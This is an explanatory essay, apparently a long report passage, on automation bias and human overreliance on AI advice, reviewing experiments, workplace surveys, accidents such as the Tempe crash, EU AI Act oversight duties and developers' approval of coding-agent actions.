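| General caution | 56 | 10 | 66 |
| Better discrimination | 72 | 10 | 82 |

She can only block or release, so she makes a mistake whenever she rejects a right recommendation and avoids one whenever she rejects a wrong one. Either way, the measure stops her from accepting four wrong recommendations. But under general caution she also rejects 16 more right ones, so she makes 12 more mistakes than before. That could still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong recommendation does more than four times as much harm as rejecting a right one (16 ÷ 4).

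### First answers, delays and advice on request

Cognitive forcing functions are measures that interrupt quick decisions. The idea comes partly from medicine, where examples include checklists and diagnostic time-outs. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three cognitive forcing functions with photographs of meals. Participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then a substitute with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time.

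Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first and could then change it, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button. These three conditions did not differ significantly from one another, so the table combines them. The analysis covered 199 people.

| Choice of ingredient to remove | No AI | Advice shown immediately | One of the three measures |
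|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose correctly overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The measures made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions, but people who saw no suggestions still did much better on those questions. For the full decision, which included the substitute, the share who followed wrong suggestions fell only from 30 to 26 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

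Overall accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that people also lost some of the benefit of good advice. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the averages imply that when it was right, correct choices fell from about 72 to 67 percent. That loss of about 5 percentage points on three-quarters of the questions nearly cancels the 19-point gain on the rest. People became somewhat better at telling good advice from bad, since their rejection of bad advice increased more than their rejection of good advice, but they apparently also became more cautious overall.

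People rated the system as more complex with the measures (2.95 out of 5) than without them (2.64), but they did not rate the task as more difficult. If the measures worked by making people think harder, the difficulty ratings did not reflect the extra effort.

The results by need for cognition complicate the explanation further. Among high scorers, the measures reduced how often people followed wrong ingredient suggestions from 77 to 57 percent, but trust in the AI also fell, from 3.89 to 3.56 out of 5. Among low scorers, trust did not change, and the fall from 50 to 37 percent was not significant. High scorers may have followed the AI less because they trusted it less, or trusted it less because thinking harder exposed its mistakes. When the advice appeared immediately, high scorers followed wrong suggestions more often than low scorers did, but low scorers made more mistakes of their own,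 and both groups chose correctly less than a tenth of the time.

In *Thinking Twice*, Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026) tested letting people answer alone before they got help from generative AI. Their 130 participants solved the bat-and-ball problem and the Monty Hall problem, a probability puzzle about switching doors in a game show. One group had no help. A second could click on any of three prepared questions for ChatGPT while solving each problem. The third could first answer alone, and nearly all did, before answering again with the same help as the second group.

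The group without help got 33 percent right and the group with immediate help got 49 percent. The third group got 38 percent right at first and 67 percent once they could use ChatGPT. The third group also used more of the prepared questions, 1.33 per person compared with 0.63 in the group with immediate help. The 41 people with immediate help used only 26 questions in total, so at least 15 of them never consulted ChatGPT.

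ChatGPT was always right in this experiment, so the result shows people making more use of good advice. It does not confirm Buçinca and colleagues' main finding, which was that people followed less bad advice. Hussein Keke and colleagues suggest that people who have committed to an answer notice when ChatGPT contradicts it, and reconsider. That fits Pennycook's account of conflict, but the third group also had a second attempt at each problem, and being asked again may itself have hinted that the first answer was wrong. Telling these explanations apart would require another group that answered twice without ChatGPT.

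### Written reasons and prompts

Besides asking people for their own answer before they see the advice, experimenters can make them think about the advice itself by asking for a reason when they accept or reject it. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tested this with 129 students on a data science course. Each student wrote a short research proposal and received eight suggestions for improving it from a language model. Four were sound, and the others cited an invented or misapplied theory, recommended irrelevant data, misinterpreted possible results or proposed an unsuitable structure. Half of the students only accepted or rejected each suggestion, and the other half also had to write a brief reason for each decision.

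Students who had to give reasons accepted 41 percent of the flawed suggestions, compared with 65 percent for the others. They accepted 86 percent of the sound ones, compared with 81 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap between the two acceptance rates was therefore 45 percentage points for students who gave reasons and 16 for the others. This result matches the "better discrimination" row of the invented table and is a clearer success than Buçinca and colleagues had. However, flawed suggestions were unusually common in this experiment, and people who meet one bad suggestion in twenty may not stay as alert.

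Among students who did not simply accept all eight suggestions, adding reasons raised the median time for the whole set of decisions from 120 to 297 seconds, or from about 15 to 37 seconds per suggestion.

The students' reasons were often thin. They accepted flawed suggestions with comments such as "worth adding", or "extra evidence always nice" for a theory with fictitious references. Some gave "Not really necessary" as their reason for rejecting every flawed suggestion. A cognitive miser could easily complete the exercise this way, yet the requirement to give reasons still improved decisions. Perhaps some students read the suggestions more carefully because they knew they would have to write something, even if their comments did not show it. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment isolates the effect of the requirement but does not show how it worked.

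Asking people to think does not always help. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans for five writing tasks and the drafts it wrote from them. Three of the plans contained a planted flaw, such as a missing step. Before giving their final feedback, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. A second group picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

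People who looked for assumptions missed the fewest flaws, and those who considered the what-if question missed the most. The difference between these two groups was the only significant one in overreliance, so neither prompt was clearly better than the "Proceed" button. The group that looked for assumptions also wrongly rejected sound plans least often, though that difference was not significant, so there is no sign that they had merely become more suspicious.

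The paper's statistical model is confusing. It appears to show that a prompt to look for assumptions made accurate feedback less likely than no prompt did, and that people were more accurate on flawed plans, although the raw results show the opposite for flawed plans. Both reversals would make sense if inaccurate answers had been counted as accurate by mistake, but there is no mention of this in the paper.

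More thought is useful only if it is about the part of the plan that might be wrong. If people accepted flawed plans only because they were not thinking, either prompt should have helped. The two groups reported similar mental load, and people considered the what-if question more helpful. But someone who imagines a step failing may take for granted that the step belongs in the plan, whereas looking for an assumption gives her a reason to question it.

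### Warnings and accountability

A warning takes almost no effort to give. Kupfer and colleagues tested one with 93 people, mostly students, who had to pick the best five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. A dashboard rated the applicants but overrated two and underrated one for each job. Participants could find these errors only by opening further pages.

Some participants read beforehand that systems like this one make errors and that they should check all the relevant information. For the first job, they opened an average of 15 of the most detailed pages about the applicants' qualifications and personality, compared with 8 for people without a warning. But they did not spend significantly longer on the task, and they chose no better. They picked an average of 4.39 of the five correct applicants for each job, while the group without a warning picked 4.10 for the first and 4.46 for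 the second. Everyone had to choose five people, so anyone who rejected an applicant the dashboard recommended had to choose another instead.

Scores were so high that they left little room for improvement. The warned group still rated their own decisions more highly than the others rated theirs (4.26 out of 5, compared with 3.72), so the extra checking seems to have given them confidence that their results did not justify. In Skitka's flight simulator, however, a warning about the two kinds of error reduced commission errors. A routine notice probably does less. All of Tao and colleagues' students saw a note that AI content can include mistakes, but those who did not have to give reasons still accepted nearly two-thirds of the flawed suggestions.

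Accountability gives people a reason to make an effort without making the work any easier. According to Kupfer and colleagues, a 2000 flight-simulator study by Skitka and colleagues found that people checked the automation more and made better decisions when they were responsible for their overall performance or decision accuracy. This response would be expected of a motivated tactician but not of a strict cognitive miser.

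Other results are less encouraging. Kupfer and colleagues told another group that data protection law obliged them to verify the dashboard's ratings, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning. This group felt more responsible than the control group but didn't check more or choose better. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues also found that accountability imposed by the experimenters made no significant difference to airline pilots.

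Kupfer and colleagues offer two possible reasons for their result. First, people in experiments may already expect someone to judge them, so telling them that they are responsible adds little. Second, other research suggests that people do better when they answer for how they reach a decision than when they answer only for how it turns out. Tao and colleagues' results fit the second reason, since their students had to account for every decision as they made it. But Kupfer's participants also expected questions about their reasoning, so the second reason does not explain Kupfer's result very well. It may matter more that these participants expected to explain themselves once, at the end, and could postpone thinking about it.

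### Easier checks

Designers can make advice easier to check instead of pushing people to make more effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this with mazes. People had to find the true exit among four, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80 percent of the time. Some also saw the AI's proposed route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so people could catch the mistake by following it.

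The highlighted route reduced acceptance of wrong answers only in the largest mazes, which were 50 squares wide. It saved people a lot of work there, whereas in small mazes they could find the exit about as easily without it. Overall accuracy in the large mazes also rose, so people had not just become warier of the AI.

When the same route appeared as a list of directions ("left, up, right" and so on), people accepted about as many wrong answers as they did without any explanation. The list contained the same information as the line, but people had to trace the directions through the maze one at a time. This is good evidence that the effort of checking matters, and it may be why many explanations of AI advice fail to reduce overreliance.

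In a small follow-up, the part of the route beyond the wall turned blue. None of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong answer, but the display had already checked the route for them. If a real system could detect its own mistakes this reliably, it would be better to have it correct them.

Vasconcelos and colleagues also varied the reward. In the largest mazes, 114 people earned 1 cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong answers when the reward was higher. They received no feedback during this part, so the result separates the effect of pay from that of feedback, which Shaw and Nave's chatbot experiment could not do. The highlighted route and the bonus both worked in the direction the cost-benefit formula predicts, since the route lowers *c*, the cost of a check, and the bonus raises *L*, the loss from a missed error.

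In another experiment, people chose repeatedly between solving a maze with only the AI's answer for 100 credits and solving it with an explanation as well for less. The offer for the option with an explanation fell each time someone took it and rose each time they refused. The amount they settled on showed how much pay they would give up to save effort. On average, people gave up about 19 more credits for a highlighted route than for written directions. They evidently valued help that made checking easier, though this does not prove that they made a similar calculation each time they accepted an answer.

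Errors in mazes are easy to catch, because a line through a wall is plainly wrong. *Transparent systems, opaque results* reports a test with an aid that recommended a manoeuvre to the left or right. People followed its wrong advice 60.6 percent of the time when the aid was more transparent and 51.3 percent when it was less transparent. The difference could be due to chance, but the result doesn't support the idea that showing people more about a system helps them catch its errors.

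Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, tested a tool that advised 23 clinicians whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19. They report that explanations reduced automation bias, but some clinicians used them to confirm what they already thought, and some needed more effort to use the tool. The clinicians always saw five cases without explanations and then five with them, and each set contained only one planted error. The apparent improvement could therefore have come from practice or from a difference between the two cases with errors.

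### When time is short

Most of these measures take time, which a hurried person lacks. With 240 payments in an eight-hour day, the fraud reviewer could fully check at most 26. A 30-second wait before each recommendation would take two hours, leaving time for only 13 full checks (10*n* + (240 − *n*) = 360). She would lose less time if she used the wait to look at the payment, as intended, but she might well answer a message instead. Writing a reason for each payment would take nearly an hour and a half if it added 22 seconds each time, as it did for the students in Tao and colleagues' study.

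The experiments by Buçinca, Tao, Ghosh and Hussein Keke and their colleagues did not vary how much time people had. Kupfer and colleagues set a ten-minute limit for each job, but it was the same for everyone. None of these studies therefore shows whether the measures would work as well under a tighter deadline.

Rieger and Manzey's luggage experiments come closer to testing first answers. A shorter deadline did not hurt the performance of people who inspected the bag before seeing the aid's advice. This suggests that a first look can still help someone in a hurry, at least when it takes only a few seconds. The fraud reviewer could form a first opinion of the school uniforms in that time, but not of the boat parts from Tallinn.

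Time pressure should least affect aids that make checking easier, because they save time. How much they save depends on how quickly people can take them in, which may be why extra information did not protect Tatasciore and Loft's participants from the effects of a shorter deadline. People can follow a highlighted route faster than they can read a paragraph of reasons.

Bonuses and accountability take up none of the reviewer's time, but they don't give her more, so she can still do only 26 full checks however much she wants to avoid mistakes. She could use those checks better by choosing the payments where an error is most likely or would cost the most. If the bank also penalised her for falling behind, she might do even fewer full checks.

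## Surveys, accidents and records of review at work

Experimenters who plant errors know which recommendations are wrong, but at work people often find out only after something has gone badly, or never. Researchers who study supervision on the job therefore depend on surveys, accident reports and computer logs. Surveys record what people say they do, which may differ from what they do. Accident reports leave out the many shifts on which a supervisor was just as inattentive but nothing went wrong. Logs cover good and bad shifts and do not depend on anyone's memory, but they record approvals and times, so researchers can only guess what supervisors were thinking.

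### What people say about checking

Since the early 1990s, psychologists have used questionnaires to measure complacency potential, a person's general tendency to monitor automation too little. Most questions on the original scale are about how much people trust particular machines, for example whether they feel safer depositing money at a cash machine than with a human teller. Merritt and colleagues wrote ten new items about handing work to automation and monitoring it when busy, and gave these and most of the original scale to 475 people online.

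People who liked handing work over were only slightly more likely to think monitoring unnecessary (a correlation of 0.14, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). On average, respondents agreed that they should pay attention to an aid's performance (4.0 out of 5). But they leaned towards agreeing that carefully watching automation takes time away from more important or interesting things (3.4).

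Respondents then imagined being very busy and estimated how often they would monitor a self-driving car, an airliner's autopilot and other machines. Those who thought monitoring unnecessary said they would do less of it (a correlation of −0.38). (The paper is inconsistent about the direction, but the wording of the items makes it clear.) The old scale did not predict the answers, and a general tendency to trust machines predicted them only weakly (−0.15). This seems to favour explanations based on effort over those based on trust, but the result is close to circular, because someone who has just agreed that monitoring is a waste of time will probably say she would do little of it. Nobody observed how much the respondents actually monitored machines.

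Need for cognition is a broader trait, and its usual questionnaire covers thinking in general, not machines. It has a mixed record of predicting checking, both in Shaw and Nave's chatbot experiments and in Buçinca's experiment with meals. An employer choosing people to supervise a machine could not safely rely on either questionnaire.

Other surveys ask people about their own work. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, collected 936 examples of AI use from 319 knowledge workers. According to PPC Land's *Study reveals complex shift in workplace critical thinking due to AI tools*, workers with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own abilities reported more, though they found it took more effort.

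The trust account predicts the link with confidence in AI. This link need not be a sign of bias, because someone who asks a chatbot to correct the spelling in an email has good reason both to trust it and to think little about the result. The self-confident workers are harder to explain as strict cognitive misers, though they may have reported more effort because they did more thinking. Lee and colleagues also relied on the workers' own reports of how critically they had thought, and a person who misses an error will not remember failing to look for it.

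In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 software developers who use AI coding agents. Of these, 64 percent said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The shares for individual types ranged from 21 percent for letting an agent read passwords and other sensitive files to 36 percent for letting it use the internet or outside services.

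Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were about as likely as other developers to approve its actions without close review (61 and 67 percent). Developers seem to have treated reviewing code and reviewing actions as separate jobs, though the sample was too small to rule out a moderate link. If skimping were mainly a personal trait, those who skipped one check should also have skipped the other.

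Half of the developers agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. That is a cost-benefit reason, at least as they remember it. Developers who found it demanding to monitor agents alongside other tasks were somewhat more likely to agree (a correlation of 0.24). A workload explanation would predict this, but the survey cannot show which came first.

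Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Perhaps some developers knew of an incident because their own hasty approval had caused it. Wu and colleagues note that approving an action without close review can be reasonable when it is familiar or low-risk, so they treat doing so as a habit rather than a mistake.

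### The crash in Tempe

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver was there to watch the road and take over if necessary. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), an analysis by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), summarises the US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation. The driver was watching a television show on her phone. The Board found that this distraction had impaired her ability to act in time, and that Uber's system had not done enough to make sure she was supervising the car.

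Nothing in these findings suggests she was overloaded or short of time. She resembles Young and Stanton's idle drivers more than the fraud reviewer with 240 payments. She fits the description of a cognitive miser only loosely, because following a television show also takes some mental effort. She seems to have given her attention to something more interesting than an uneventful road, a temptation that Merritt's respondents recognised. She also did not accept a wrong answer because it came to mind easily. If she was not looking at the road, she had no conflict between the car's behaviour and her own judgment to notice.

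The Board's criticism of Uber addresses the separate question of why one person's lapse could go uncorrected long enough to kill someone. This criticism is compatible with the miser explanation. If people predictably stop watching a machine that rarely requires intervention, a company that depends on their watching has designed its system badly. To tell how much was due to this driver and how much to the job, investigators would need to know what other safety drivers did on trips without a crash. If most of them also looked at their phones, replacing her would have done little to fix the problem.

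The EDPS warns that labels such as "pilot error" can hide poor training, confusing displays and pressure from employers. Poor training was a factor in the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. The pilots had depended on the automation without understanding it well enough, and when it failed they could not fly the aircraft properly by hand.

Staff in some offices had reasons to accept a machine's output that had little to do with how people think. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. The rules allowed advisers to override it, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, many employees issued automated demands for the repayment of welfare benefits without reviewing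 them properly. Their targets rewarded the number of demands issued over accuracy. The record of an accepted decision looks the same whether an adviser's manager forbade her to override the algorithm or she never thought about it.

### Why a high approval rate proves little

The EDPS also describes an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. Police officers followed the system's recommendations in 95 percent of cases. That figure would be alarming if the system were often wrong, but not if it were right about 95 percent of the time.

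An invented example shows how little an approval rate reveals. Three reviewers each handle 1,000 requests, of which 30 ought to be refused.

| Reviewer | Bad requests refused (of 30) | Good requests refused (of 970) | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks everything perfectly | 30 | 0 | 97% |
| Refuses 30 at random | about 1 | about 29 | 97% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The perfect reviewer and the one who refuses requests at random have the same approval rate, which is only three percentage points lower than that of the reviewer who approves everything. To measure overreliance, researchers need to know which requests were bad and whether the reviewer could have identified them.

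Medical records sometimes allow this because other doctors can re-examine the evidence later. In *Black Box Warning*, Schwartz, Link and colleagues (2023) cite research on heart traces that a machine had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and in 10 percent they gave patients unnecessary drugs. Since the clinicians had access to the traces, this is much better evidence of overreliance than VioGén's 95 percent. Schwartz and colleagues attribute such errors to people's tendency to take "the cognitive path of least resistance". But the figures would be the same if the clinicians had studied the traces carefully and misread them.

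Records of review time have a similar weakness. A reviewer who approves a ten-page file in two seconds has not read it, but most records are less clear.

### Approving the work of coding agents

Coding agents produce unusually detailed records of approval because the software logs each request and its answer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97 percent of its permission requests but reject 39 percent of the plans it presents.

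A plan usually takes longer to read than a single command, so a strict cognitive miser should be at least as willing to approve it without careful review. Users may reasonably focus their effort on plans because a bad one can waste an hour's work, while most commands are routine. People also reject plans for reasons of taste, so the 39 percent figure doesn't measure how many errors they caught.

The 97 percent approval rate covers only the permission requests that users have not turned off, so it leaves out much of the work they supervise least. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

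Anthropic also ran a test in which the right answer was known. A research company paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

Mitchell and colleagues' idea of approval fatigue would predict this fall. But unless Anthropic chose the moment of the swap at random, testers who had already seen 50 requests may have been clicking faster from the start. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer would and, on the cost-benefit account, little reason to read each command. Anthropic published the figures when announcing an automated replacement for these approvals, so it had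 an interest in showing that human review works badly. Even so, 86 percent is a very high acceptance rate for a plainly dangerous command, and it is far stronger evidence than the 97 percent.

Experienced users seem to supervise differently from new ones. According to jc-aiwiki's summary of a February 2026 Anthropic study, new users let Claude Code run without asking for approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5 to about 9 percent. Experienced users may have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong, which could be a better use of limited attention. Or they may have interrupted more because they had no other way to object once the agent stopped asking for approval.

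Part of the change may be unrelated to vigilance. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reprints text from the study, notes that Claude Code asks for approval of every action by default, so some users may just have learned to change a setting they never liked. People who dislike the agent presumably also stop using it, so the remaining experienced users would be the more trusting ones.

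Following the same people over time avoids this last problem. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from coding agents, with 11,429 reviews over about seven months. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which another person normally reviews before it becomes part of the code.

| | Earlier reviews | Later reviews |
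|---|---|---|
| Approved | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Median time from request to review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |

The approval rate for agents' code rose from 27.9 percent in the earliest tenth of reviews to 42.4 percent in the latest, while comments on particular lines fell from an average of 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of changes written by people in the same projects fell over roughly the same months, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues conclude that habituation explains the pattern better than justified trust, because reviewers who had only learned that agents were reliable would have kept inspecting their code as closely.

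That conclusion depends on treating comments as a measure of inspection. If the code improved, approvals would rise and comments would fall even if reviewers still read every line, because they would find fewer problems. The agents received updates during the period, and the researchers had no measure of the quality of the agents' code. They found that approval followed each reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date, but the two increase together for any one person and are hard to separate. The longer times include the hours a request spent waiting, so they do not show how long anyone spent reading and might reflect a growing backlog.

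Approval records also miss the checking that people do afterwards. Someone who approves an edit at once, then checks the result and discards it, would look careless in an approval log. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) analysed almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. These developers interrupted the agent in 4.5 percent of turns, and in another 45.7 percent they corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure. Only 59.4 percent of the code that agents wrote survived into the version the developers saved.

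Developers kept 65.0 percent of the agent's code in sessions where it wrote nearly everything they saved, a higher share than in other sessions. An automatic scan found about 3.2 times as many new security weaknesses per line in that code as in code that developers and agents had written together. This is consistent with people checking less when they hand over all the writing, but these developers may also have chosen different kinds of project or already cared less about security. The developers were early adopters who did not mind strangers reading their logs, so they may have been more or less careful than most.

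### What the law assumes

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as some of those used in education, asylum and criminal proceedings. Under Article 14, the provider, usually the company that develops the system, must enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output". Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that this is the only psychological bias the Act names, and that to their knowledge no earlier EU law had explicitly named any.

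Laux and Ruschemeier object that the duty falls on only one of the parties that should bear it. A software company can improve the display and the instructions, but the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, decides how much work each person has. On the fraud desk, the bank sets the workload of 120 cases a day. Article 26 requires deployers to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should share the duty as far as they control the causes of that bias.

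Laux and Ruschemeier also worry that providers will satisfy Article 14 with a simple notice. The experiments with warnings partly justify that worry, since Kupfer's participants opened more pages after a warning but chose no better. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore think the law should demand measures that actually reduce the bias. But a provider that overdid this could make overseers so suspicious that they reject good recommendations.

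Automation bias would be hard to prove in court. Establishing a bias usually takes many decisions, so one bad approval is not enough. Expert witnesses could examine the times of decisions for signs of inattention, but those times are as ambiguous in court as they are in research. Sometimes people also disagree about whether the machine was wrong. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of hiring software that invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview. The women's rate is 75 percent of the men's (0.3 ÷ 0.4), below the provider's own fairness threshold of 80 percent. A recruiter might still judge the selection fair, and EU discrimination law does not bind her to the provider's threshold. If she approved it, nobody could tell from the numbers alone whether she deferred to the software or disagreed with the threshold.

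The EDPS puts more weight on working conditions and less on awareness. It rejects the assumption that a decision stops being automated because a person signs it. It adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research. Overseers need a way to intervene, the information to judge the system's decisions, the freedom to overrule it, and intentions that suit the role. A person could meet all four and still accept a wrong answer to save effort.

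The EDPS also asks organisations to allow enough time for review, citing a 2017 paper by Cummings on how urgent decisions can worsen automation bias. Experiments on time pressure give only mixed support for that effect, but they do show that hurried people search less. More time would not help with every kind of failure. The EDPS describes a study in which 1,400 professionals were no more inclined to follow fair recommendations about hiring and lending than unfair ones. They tended to put their company's interests first, which they could still do with more time to think.

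Some airport X-ray machines insert pictures of fictional weapons into images of real bags at unpredictable moments, and immediately show the screener whether she caught them. The EDPS recommends this practice to keep people alert, but it also produces better records than ordinary logs because the correct answer to each invented case is known. A bank could add two invented payments with wrong recommendations to the fraud reviewer's queue each day. If she missed 10 of the 40 she saw in 20 working days, the bank could estimate how often she accepts errors. With enough such cases, it could compare her busy days with her quiet ones.
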